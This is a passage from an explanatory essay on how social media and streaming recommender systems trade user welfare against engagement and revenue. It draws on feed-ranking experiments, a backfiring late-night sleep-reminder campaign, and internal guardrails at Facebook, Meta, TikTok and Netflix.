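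Ranking does at least two things: it finds posts that suit the user, and it favours posts that provoke a reaction. Chronological and random feeds remove both, so the 20% and 35% losses don't measure how much usage a platform would lose by making its feed less harmful. Someone who misses a friend's wedding photographs because a shop has posted ten times since has lost something of value, and will probably use the feed less. To learn how much a platform gains from provocation alone, researchers have to keep personal relevance in place and change only what the ranking rewards.

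### Reordering the feed

Milli and colleagues found that people felt angry or sad when they read the political tweets Twitter's algorithm recommended, and that they did not prefer these tweets to the alternatives. Ranking by users' stated preferences would have reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but might have shown people more posts from their own side. The study compared only which tweets each ranking would select. Nobody used the alternative feed long enough to show whether they would have visited Twitter more or less.

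In an experiment published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility towards the opposing party further down people's X feeds for ten days. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment was too short to show a change in habits.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report a test that lasted six months, around the US presidential election of 2024. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents, and a panel of academics judged the entries. They tested three entries and two algorithms of their own on 9,386 people, with a control group, on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time:

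- One algorithm promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same but also demoted insults, outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected people in both parties to find valuable.
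- The last added news from 95 credible sources, matched to the user's interests.

Taken together, the algorithms narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 points. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. The three platforms belong to different companies, so the gain on X does not offset the losses for Facebook or Reddit.

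The increase on X contradicts the assumption that an engagement-based feed already gets as much time from users as it can. A platform can be inside Cunningham's trade-off curve, where a different ranking would both increase engagement and make the feed less divisive. Stray and colleagues conclude that economic trade-offs do not rule out healthier algorithms.

That is fair for small changes, but nobody knows why X was different. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that the new rankings were a relief and people stayed longer. The ranking that favoured posts with appeal to both parties doesn't fit this explanation well. It should have been a relief too, but it significantly reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two platforms.

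More time on X does not mean that users were happier, either. Across all five algorithms and three platforms, people reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both displaced posts that users might have valued, and news is often unpleasant. The algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant decline in reported experience.

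The extension worked only on computers. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the last survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between algorithms. If a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, creators would change what they post, which might increase the effects on both polarisation and usage.

A smaller redesign has produced encouraging results on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an algorithm that varies how extreme the posts in a feed are. Compared with engagement-based ranking, it exposed people to less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience. Enjoyment is useful to measure, but it doesn't establish that people will keep coming back for months.

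### The sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a campaign against late-night scrolling that had the opposite of its intended effect. The campaign ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users, who spend about 1.8 hours a day on it. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

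From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform gave these videos a small bonus in the ranking for a randomly chosen 10% of its users:

score = usual score + b

The bonus b applied only between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and stopped for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. Reminders still had to compete with other videos, so many people in the treatment group never got one. Among the 100,000 users Luo and colleagues studied from each group, about 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

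During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the majority who saw no reminder. Total use stayed about 0.8–1.0% higher for another six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had learned from people's reactions to the videos. An invented example shows the steps:

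1. Before the campaign, the system underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos. It gives them a score of 0.25, when 0.40 would be accurate, and a video needs 0.30 to enter the feed.
2. The user therefore never sees a celebrity video and cannot show any interest in one. The low estimate stays in place because nothing contradicts it.
3. The campaign adds a bonus of 0.10. A reminder now scores 0.35 and appears in the feed.
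4. The user recognises the actor and watches to the end. The system treats this as evidence of interest and raises its estimate for similar videos to 0.32.
5. The bonus ends, but other celebrity videos now reach the feed without it. The feed suits the user better than before, so they stay longer, including at night.

The video's message doesn't affect this, because the system records that the user watched a celebrity and doesn't need to record that the celebrity told them to go to bed.

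Several findings support this account. People who never opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. were unaffected. People also did not watch more live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking does not control, so the campaign probably did not simply make them fonder of the platform. The mix of recommended videos also shifted toward categories popular with viewers of celebrity content and away from books, cars and farming, and this change persisted for eight weeks.

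However, the experiment randomised only the bonus, not the learning. It establishes that the campaign increased usage, but the role of learning is an inference, and some results fit that explanation poorly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.58% of its previous level, while the share for games rose by 3.89%. People who stay up later may also watch different things at that hour, which would change the mix of recommendations even if the system had learned nothing. Luo and colleagues expected the strongest response among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

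The effect is also surprisingly large. If it came entirely from people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use must have almost doubled during the campaign week. Yet each of them got at most one boosted video, on a platform where users receive about 400 videos a day.

A simple change to the design would distinguish the two explanations. The platform could show reminders to two groups but keep one group's reactions to them out of the data that trains the recommender. If late-night use rose only in the group whose reactions the system learned from, learning would be the cause. If so, keeping such reactions out of training would also be an easy way to stop a welfare campaign from backfiring.

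Counting how many people saw the reminders, or how many watched to the end, would have made the campaign look like a success. To find out whether a welfare measure works, a firm has to track the behaviour it is trying to change, keep a control group, and keep measuring for weeks after the measure ends. Luo and colleagues point out that platforms could also use such campaigns to learn what else people will watch, which is in tension with the purpose of this one. The campaign's failure was probably profitable for the platform, because its income from advertising, gifts to live-streamers and sales commissions grows with usage.

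### Lost value or less compulsion?

People spend more time on social media than they would like. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for about a third of social media use on average. In the experiment behind this estimate, people who were paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments stopped. People who were given an app for setting their own time limits used it to cut back substantially and were willing to pay for it. According to the Brookings policy brief, short-term reductions in use also modestly improved people's own ratings of their addiction and well-being.

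On this estimate, a feed could lose a lot of usage while leaving its users better off. The experiment also suggests how to tell whether a change has removed compulsive use or something users value. If it has removed compulsive use, they should be willing to keep the change or even pay for it, should not quickly return to their old usage when they can, and should feel no worse. If they have lost something they value, they should look for a substitute and want the old feed back.

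By these standards, the drop in usage after hiding toxic posts is ambiguous. People moved much of the lost time to other social media, which suggests they were looking for a substitute, though a compulsive user might do the same. At the end of the experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked participants about their well-being and how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to keep the extension for another month. Hiding toxic content had no significant effect on either answer, but only 384 people answered the survey, too few to rule out moderate effects.

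The same researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, who copied out social media posts as practice for a longer paid task. Some saw a post expressing hatred of a racial group, while others saw the same post with one word changed to make it harmless. The hateful version made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments, but it also led them to rate the posts as less entertaining and to ask for $0.62 more, on an average of $13.61, to copy out 100 further posts. The difference in payment is not statistically significant when the researchers exclude people from the pilot study, and a post with a swear word had no effect on the payment people asked for. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer mentions welfare.

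A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) again used an extension to hide toxic posts for six weeks, this time on Facebook, X and Reddit, and gave 664 people standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression before and after. Symptoms got worse by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Part of the control group had the same proportion of posts hidden at random and showed no such effect, so the cause was probably the loss of toxic posts rather than having fewer posts overall.

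The researchers think that hostile posts are often part of people's social lives. A rude post from a friend still tells you what your friends are arguing about. Treated users reported more loneliness, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal acquaintances. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic. If this is right, platforms that hide toxic posts lose some usage because their feeds become less valuable to users.

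The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the main analysis, although dropping out was unrelated to the treatment. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a larger, longer experiment, but they used a different questionnaire, and only one of their five algorithms demoted toxic posts.

| Study | Change | Usage | Users' own reports |
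|---|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Hid toxic text | Down on Facebook and YouTube | No significant change in well-being |
| *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* | Hid toxic text | Not studied | More anxiety and depression |
| Stray and colleagues | Promoted or added constructive posts and news | Down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X | Slightly worse experiences, no change in well-being |
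| Luo and colleagues | Promoted sleep reminders | Up | Not collected |
| Allcott and colleagues | Paid people to cut back, or let them set limits | Down | Modest improvement in well-being |

The clearest sign of less compulsion comes from the experiment that helped people use the feed less without changing the feed itself. No change to the feed has been shown to both reduce usage and improve users' well-being. The figures from the chronological and random feeds cover only time spent and exposure to content, so they don't show whether people felt better off.

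There are also reasons beyond users' well-being to hide toxic posts. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* cites strong evidence that reducing the supply of hateful content can curb offline hate crimes. Like other externalities, this benefit would not show up in usage figures or user surveys.

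## How do firms choose when user welfare and a business metric conflict?

Outside researchers ran most of the experiments in which a gentler feed reduced usage, so nobody had to decide whether to keep it. Inside a firm, managers usually make that decision at a launch review, where they look at the test results and approve the change, reject it or send it back to the team that proposed it.

In September 2021, TikTok staff asked for approval to add a page showing users how long they had spent on the app. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), from a lawsuit against the company, their document included the effect they expected on usage and the largest drop leaders would accept.

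Firms make much of this choice before any review, when they set targets for teams. Cunningham writes that firms often give teams short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure than retention. A team with a target for comments has little reason to propose a change that reduces comments, even if the firm's leaders would have approved it. He adds that goals and guardrails are always flexible and often exist to give teams an incentive. He thinks a firm's real preferences are close to linear over the small changes most tests produce, so losing 0.2% of visits is about twice as bad as losing 0.1%. If so, the firm's decisions imply an exchange rate between harm and business metrics.

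### How a limit sets a price

Suppose a firm can count both the harm that a change prevents and the revenue it costs. With an exchange rate of λ dollars per unit of harm, the firm should approve the change if

λ × harm prevented > revenue lost

A firm that gives up $20 to prevent one fraud but refuses to give up $40 has put λ somewhere between the two.

Managers more often set a limit on the loss. In a hypothetical example, they tell an anti-fraud team with five possible measures that its work may reduce revenue by at most $10 million over six months.

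| Measure | Frauds prevented | Revenue lost | Cost per fraud prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | $2 million | $5 |
| B | 300,000 | $3 million | $10 |
| C | 250,000 | $5 million | $20 |
| D | 200,000 | $8 million | $40 |
| E | 100,000 | $10 million | $100 |

The team adopts A, B and C, which prevent 950,000 frauds and use up the limit. Adding D would exceed the limit, which therefore sets the price of a fraud at between $20 and $40. If each fraud costs its victim $300, D would save victims $60 million and cost the firm $8 million in revenue, but the firm will not adopt it. Raising the limit to $18 million would allow the team to adopt D and raise the price to between $40 and $100.

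A limit of this kind doesn't change with the amount of harm. Suppose fraud doubles, and each measure prevents twice as many cases for the same loss of revenue. The team still stops after C, and the implied price falls to between $10 and $20. A firm with a fixed price of $30 would also adopt D, which now costs $20 per fraud prevented.

Limits on how much safety work may reduce a business metric are convenient because the finance department can plan around them and nobody has to decide what a fraud victim's savings or a teenager's sleep is worth. Their effect depends on whether they apply to each feature or to all of a team's work. If each safety feature is allowed to reduce usage by 0.1%, ten features could reduce it by about 1%. If a single limit covers everything a team does, its safety projects compete for the same allowance.

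### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour posts that got friends and relatives talking to each other ("meaningful social interactions") over videos and articles that people consumed passively. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable, and thought this would be good for the business in the long run.

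Later that month Zuckerberg told investors that recent changes had already reduced use by about 50 million hours a day. That was roughly 5%, or about two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users. Facebook was thus willing to lose a noticeable amount of viewing time and to tell its shareholders so. The figure doesn't measure how much the new ranking reduced use, because the changes included showing fewer viral videos in late 2017.

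The company had a commercial reason too. According to internal documents reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, comments and original posts had been declining, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. One user's comment also gives other users a reason to come back, a benefit that an A/B test can miss just as it misses harm to outsiders. Cunningham says platforms will therefore accept a small loss in measured retention for more engagement.

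Facebook turned the new goal into a points system in which a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. For some posts, the ranking also counted interactions Facebook expected further down a chain of reshares. But people also write long comments when they are arguing. Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and political parties in Europe complained that they now had to post more attacks to be seen. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. This estimate is the party's description of its own strategy, not an experimental result, but the party had no obvious reason to invent it.

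Facebook accepted some of the fixes its staff proposed. In 2020, for example, it stopped using predictions about later reshares to rank posts on civic and health topics. Staff who worked on the platform's harms wanted to extend this change to other subjects. According to an internal account of a meeting that April, Zuckerberg did not want to go further if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, a metric Facebook had introduced two years earlier to measure users' welfare. By 2020 it was a business metric, and protecting it conflicted with a proposal to improve users' welfare.

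Firms can misjudge the trade-off between user welfare and engagement, as Facebook did with the angry emoji. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, and that its data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook reduced the weight on anger in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not fall. Facebook took about three years to learn that it could make this change with almost no loss of engagement.

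Facebook replied to the *Journal* that any ranking system will be exploited in some ways, which is why it has staff who look for such problems. It also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. The second point addresses a broader accusation than Facebook's researchers had made. They had said that this ranking rewarded anger more than the alternatives would.

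### "Bad for the world"

Facebook got a more direct measure of harm by asking users in a survey whether posts were good or bad for the world. A team used the answers to train a model that predicted which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*).

The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary. The second version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

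Cunningham's trade-off curve, described earlier, suggests why a weaker demotion might reduce engagement so little. A feed that ranks purely by engagement is at the peak of the engagement curve, which is flat there, so a small step away from that ranking loses almost no engagement.

| Weight on harm | Engagement | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| −0.1 | 1.99 | 0.41 |
| −0.5 | 1.74 | −0.41 |

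The weaker demotion achieves about 19% of the stronger one's reduction in harm, with about 4% of its loss in engagement. If sessions follow engagement, a firm that refuses to lose any measurable number of sessions will still adopt some demotion, but only a mild one. The report omits the actual sizes of the effects on sessions and harmful posts, so we can't calculate how many sessions Facebook was willing to lose for a given reduction in harm. We also can't tell from these early tests how the stronger version would have affected visits after a year, because the effects of changes to content quality sometimes reverse.

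Political risk also influenced these decisions. Employees complained that they often had to show that a fix would not anger powerful partisans or hurt growth. According to people who knew of the discussions, policy executives vetoed a tool called "correct the record", which would have told users when they had interacted with false news. The executives feared that most of the notices would go to people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. Facebook also had a system for demoting "hate bait", posts that attract floods of hateful comments without breaking the rules themselves, but used it only for groups, not pages.

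Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity division, disputed this account. He said that "correct the record" had not worked as well as hoped, and that using the hate-bait system on pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments or let opponents sabotage a page by flooding it with abuse. He denied that Facebook had shelved either project because of politics or lost usage. A spokesman added that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who had spoken to the reporters had no authority over the decisions.

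Facebook temporarily put quality first when it saw an emergency. A few days after the 2020 US election, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's secret scores for the quality of news publishers. Posts from CNN and NPR became more visible, and posts from highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

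Decisions like these can hurt a firm in ways that A/B tests don't measure. In a survey that month, about half of Facebook's employees felt the company had a positive impact on the world, down from roughly three-quarters earlier in the year. The share who intended to stay also fell.

### A limit on fighting scams

Advertisers bid for places in the feed through a separate ranking auction, so the business cost of removing a harmful ad is easier to see than that of removing a harmful post. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a November 2025 Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents.

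In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams, illegal gambling, banned medical products and other prohibited goods would bring in about 10.1% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Scam ads that showed clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that it was showing users 15 billion of them a day.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year. Revenue in that period was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. The limit covered revenue lost by blocking scams and by blocking honest advertisements by mistake, so a less accurate detector would reach it sooner.

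If prohibited advertisements still brought in 10.1% of revenue, they earned Meta about $9.1 billion in those six months, and the limit was 1.5% of that sum. But Meta also planned to reduce their share of revenue to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut alone would reduce half-year revenue by about $2.5 billion at the 2025 level, nearly 19 times the limit.

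The two plans can be compatible because the next bidder gets the slot when Meta removes an ad. If a scammer would have paid $10 for a slot and an honest shop pays $9.50, removing the scam costs Meta only 50 cents. To cut $2.5 billion of prohibited advertising and lose no more than $135 million, Meta would have to recover about 95% of the money from replacement ads. It could also meet its target without removing many ads if other revenue grew fast enough.

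Meta's rule for banning advertisers implies another exchange rate. Its automated systems banned an advertiser only if they were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suppose a firm chooses such a threshold by weighing two mistakes, a ban on an honest advertiser and a failure to ban a fraudulent one. At the threshold p, the expected costs of the two mistakes are equal:

p × cost of missing a fraudster = (1 − p) × cost of banning an honest advertiser

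A firm that bans advertisers only when it is at least 95% sure they are fraudulent treats banning an honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster carry on (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). That ratio might be reasonable if a ban would ruin a small shop and the scam were trivial, but it is hard to defend where victims can lose their savings.

Below the threshold, Meta used "penalty bids", which made suspected fraudsters pay more to win an auction. A simplified auction illustrates the effect on revenue. Meta counts a suspect's bid at 80% of its value, and the highest bidder after this discount wins and pays just enough to beat the second.

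- The suspect bids $10 and an honest rival bids $9. Without the penalty, the suspect wins and pays $9. With it, the suspect's bid counts as $8, so the rival wins and pays $8. Meta loses $1.
- The suspect bids $10 and the rival bids $7. The suspect wins either way, but pays $7 without the penalty and $8.75 with it, because 80% of $8.75 is $7. Meta gains $1.75.

The penalty therefore reduces the number of scams people see while earning Meta more from the ones that remain. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests after the launch found fewer reports of scams and a slight decline in total advertising revenue. If so, the improvement cost Meta some revenue, though less than a ban would have.

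Stone said that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That is substantial progress if the number of reports reflects the number of scams, but users may stop reporting scams if they find that it achieves nothing. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers who had sent users messages.

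A second investigation, published in December 2025, suggests that Meta could reduce prohibited advertising quickly when it chose to. Reuters reported that about 19% of Meta's revenue from advertisers in China, more than $3 billion a year, came from banned advertisements. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to one document, Meta then asked the team to pause because of a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". The company later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

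Staff later found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had brought in $28 million from prohibited advertisements in one month. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled most of them, another replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, after checking that colleagues working on advertising growth had no objection. Stone said that these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

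The limits affected some victims more than others. In 2022 Meta told its staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. At the time, Meta classed other scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem. A shopper who loses $50 to a fake store has much less influence over Meta's revenue than the brand that the store impersonates.

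### TikTok's one-hour prompt

In 2023 TikTok announced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18. When the hour is up, the app asks whether they are ready to close it and tells them to enter the passcode 1234 if they want to continue. They can also change the limit or turn it off. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, TikTok considered making teenagers choose their own code but decided that having to remember it would create too much "friction".

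The state's complaint, which draws on internal documents that TikTok handed over to investigators, alleges that TikTok limited how far the prompt could reduce the number of young users and the time people spent on the app. It also alleges that TikTok would have to revisit the design if teenagers' daily use fell by more than a set amount. The figures are redacted in the public copy, and TikTok disputes the allegations.

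In a related case from 2021, TikTok allowed "a maximum 5% drop in stay time" for minors in the document seeking approval for the screen-time page. The State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) reports the same limit for "several safety features" without listing them, so the limit may or may not have applied to the later prompt. Both states also quote an instruction from TikTok's leaders that screen-time tools should have no impact on retention.

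The prompt's effect became public because Kentucky's attorney general filed a similar lawsuit with faulty redactions, and reporters recovered the hidden text by copying and pasting it. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that teenagers in TikTok's test used the app for about 108.5 minutes a day without the prompt and 107 minutes with it. This 1.4% fall left the average at nearly double the supposed limit.

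The 5% allowance was fairly generous by industry standards. Massachusetts cites an estimate that TikTok earned about $2 billion from US users aged 13 to 17 in 2022. If revenue were proportional to time spent, a 5% drop would cost about $100 million a year, and the prompt's 1.4% drop about $28 million. Instagram, by comparison, has launched changes because they raised sessions by 0.03%. The ban on any loss of retention was much stricter, since even a feature that users liked could violate it by helping a few of them leave.

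For most harms, a firm can hope to find a measure that prevents much of the harm while losing little revenue. Excessive use is different because the minutes that harm the user also earn the revenue. A 5% limit on lost time therefore also limits how much the firm can reduce excessive use. For a teenager who spends 108.5 minutes a day on the app, it allows a reduction of just over five minutes.

A guardrail can also shape a feature before anyone tests it, because a designer who knows that a strong tool would probably fail the review has good reason to propose a weak one. None of the tools came near the 5% limit in the results that have become public. Staff did not expect the screen-time page to have a significant effect, because it was "only improving awareness and is not an intervention". It had no significant effect, and neither did an optional weekly summary of screen time. TikTok's research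 had found that users wanted stricter tools, such as harder passcodes and a wait before the app reopened.

Massachusetts alleges that TikTok's first measure of success for its screen-time prompt was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and that reducing the time teenagers spent on the app was not among the measures. The prompt barely reduced that time, and TikTok did not reconsider the design, though it would have had to if the reduction had been too large. A product manager said of the screen-time tools in general that the "goal is not to reduce the time spent".

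In response to the Kentucky disclosures, TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He pointed to safeguards such as default time limits, parental controls and private accounts for users under 16. Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, had said in 2023 that the company did not aim to maximise time spent, and that a business does best when customers have a healthy relationship with its product. A healthy relationship may be best for the business over several years, but TikTok's guardrails protected short-run usage, which left staff no way to act on that principle.

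TikTok's owner, ByteDance, made a different choice in China. Its app there, Douyin, limits some minors to 40 minutes a day and restricts the hours when they can use it. People who scroll for too long may face a five-second pause between videos. Massachusetts quotes internal documents in which TikTok recognised that such restrictions help teenagers and heavy users control extreme use. ByteDance therefore knew how to build stronger limits and was willing to accept their effect on its business in at least one market.

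### When firms accept a cost

Firms have given up usage and money to reduce harm. Facebook announced in 2018 that it expected users to spend less time on the platform, and YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos even though watch time initially fell. Meta has told investors that its efforts against illicit advertising reduce its revenue, and that the effect may become material.

Content moderation is the largest regular expense of this kind. Cunningham estimates that it accounts for around 5% of total costs and changes retention by 0.1% or less. A firm with $100 billion in revenue and $60 billion in costs would therefore spend $3 billion a year on moderation. Even if all the effects on retention were gains and raised revenue by 0.1%, they would be worth only $100 million, a thirtieth of what the firm spends on moderation.

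This comparison shows that retention alone doesn't explain the spending, but it probably exaggerates how much firms sacrifice. The 5% is the cost of the whole moderation system, while retention experiments usually test a small change to it. A platform that removed nothing would fill up with spam, pornography and abuse, and would presumably lose far more than 0.1% of its users. Moderation as a whole can therefore be very valuable even when a little more of it brings no extra visits. The 5% is also one former insider's rough estimate for several platforms, not a figure from any firm's accounts.

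Outside pressure to moderate content helps explain why firms put much more effort into preventing some harms than others. A firm will spend a lot to keep nudity away from a major advertiser's campaign, because the advertiser can take its budget elsewhere. It has less incentive to keep a teenager from staying up until two in the morning on its platform, because nobody with similar influence complains.

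Even when a firm is willing to accept a loss on a business metric, it may not want to say why. According to Cunningham, platforms fear taking sides, so they justify limits on sensitive content by citing user preferences or retention. Google's Jigsaw group, for instance, defines a toxic comment as one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, so the definition itself includes a commercial reason to limit such comments. If rude comments turn out to keep people on the platform, a team that promised better retention will have trouble defending its work.

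This reluctance also increases the engagement a firm loses when it makes its platform safer. Platforms often demote posts that spread in a suspicious pattern because the pattern is correlated with misinformation. Cunningham points out that it would be more accurate to use the pattern as one input to a misinformation classifier and demote the posts the classifier identifies. Demoting posts on the pattern alone affects more harmless posts, so the firm loses more engagement for each piece of misinformation it demotes. If the firm limits how much usage it will lose, it can adopt fewer safety measures.

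### What the documents leave out

These cases are a selected sample, because employees tend to leak documents about decisions they object to, and lawyers quote the passages that help their case. Neither would be interested in a routine review in which managers accepted a small loss of visits for a better feed. The TikTok complaints also don't independently confirm one another, because fourteen attorneys general investigated the company together and several states' filings contain the same sentences.

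Some of the missing evidence would make firms look worse. If a team never made a proposal because everyone knew it would fail, there is no record of it. Research may also have become less candid after the "Facebook Files", the 2021 articles based on leaked documents, including those about meaningful social interactions. Anneke Buffone studied problematic use and screen-time controls during almost seven years at Meta, and later testified as an expert witness in Tennessee's lawsuit against the company. She was interviewed for *Der Algorithmus zieht dich digital aus* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026), which reports that critical questions became harder to ask at Meta after the leak and that researchers worded their recommendations more cautiously.

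The documents therefore can't show how often firms put a metric ahead of their users. They are better evidence about standing rules than about single decisions, because one rejected proposal may have been an exception or a bad idea, but a revenue limit applies to everything a team does while it is in force. If Meta's 0.15% revenue limit was binding, which the company denies, it constrained every choice its advertiser-vetting team made for six months.

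## Do subscriptions, competition and advertisers change the incentive?

Meta and TikTok earn most of their money from advertising, and critics often blame it for how the companies' recommenders behave. A firm that sells its users' time to advertisers wants more of that time, whether or not users are glad they spent it. A subscription service has to persuade its customers every month that it is worth the money. If advertising is the cause, changing the business model should make alignment profitable, and a rival with a better business model might win users over.

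### What one more hour is worth

The value of one more hour of use to an advertising-funded firm is roughly

a × p + r × F − c

Here a is the number of advertisements shown in the hour and p is the price of each. The change that the hour makes to the user's chance of staying is r, the future profit from a user who stays is F, and the cost of serving the hour is c. For a firm funded only by subscriptions, the value is

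r × F − c

Suppose the advertising firm shows 40 advertisements an hour at $6.72 per thousand views, Facebook's US price in 2022. It then earns 27 cents an hour. Let F be $100 and c be one cent for both firms.

| Type of hour | Effect on chance of staying | Advertising firm | Subscription firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user values it | +0.1 points | +36 cents | +9 cents |
| It makes no difference | 0 | +26 cents | −1 cent |
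| The user regrets it and trusts the service less | −0.1 points | +16 cents | −11 cents |
| The user regrets it but forms a habit | +0.1 points | +36 cents | +9 cents |

The third row supports the case for subscriptions. The advertising firm profits from an hour that drives users away if it lowers their chance of staying by less than about 0.26 points, while the subscription firm loses money on it. But the first and last rows look the same to both firms. The subscription firm profits from whatever keeps people paying, which can include a habit they would rather not have.

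*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) supports the critics in theory. In its model, platforms that choose to show no advertisements also choose the highest quality, followed by those that mix advertising with subscriptions, and then by those that are free to everyone. The model leaves out the possibility that better content attracts more attention and so makes advertising more valuable, which would give ad-funded platforms a reason to raise quality.

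### What Netflix trains its system to do

By 2015, Netflix judged its algorithms by retention and medium-term engagement (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, *The Netflix Recommender System*). But its engineers find it impractical to train a recommender on retention alone (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024, *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*). Instead, they train it on a proxy reward calculated from what a member does with each recommendation, such as playing a show, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up.

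Members may take weeks to finish a series, and a system that waited that long would be out of date. Another model therefore predicts the missing reactions from what the member has done so far. Pan and colleagues report that models that do better on past data often bring no improvement in live tests or make things worse. This usually happens when the proxy reward does not fully match long-term satisfaction. The engineers then revise the reward and test again.

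*GenRec* (2026) describes a newer Netflix ranker built on a language model. Separate models estimate how strongly each kind of action goes with long-term outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. Training then gives more weight to the actions with the strongest links:

total ranking loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + …

Netflix's engineers worried that without weighting some kinds of viewing more heavily than others, the system might favour binge-watching over discovery. For example, if finishing the first episode of an unfamiliar series had a hypothetical weight of 2 and starting another episode of a familiar one had a weight of 0.5, a mistake about the first would count four times as much. Other weights serve business aims, such as a balance between films, games and live events.

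Netflix tested the new ranker for four weeks on about 10% of its traffic, and its core online metric rose by 0.006%. The test compared the ranker with the whole existing system, so the gain is weak evidence about the rewards themselves. Netflix also learns the links between actions and outcomes from past data, which exposes it to the surrogate paradox described earlier. Its business model gives it a reason to care about satisfaction, but like Meta, it has to infer satisfaction from behaviour.

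### What recommendations are worth to Netflix

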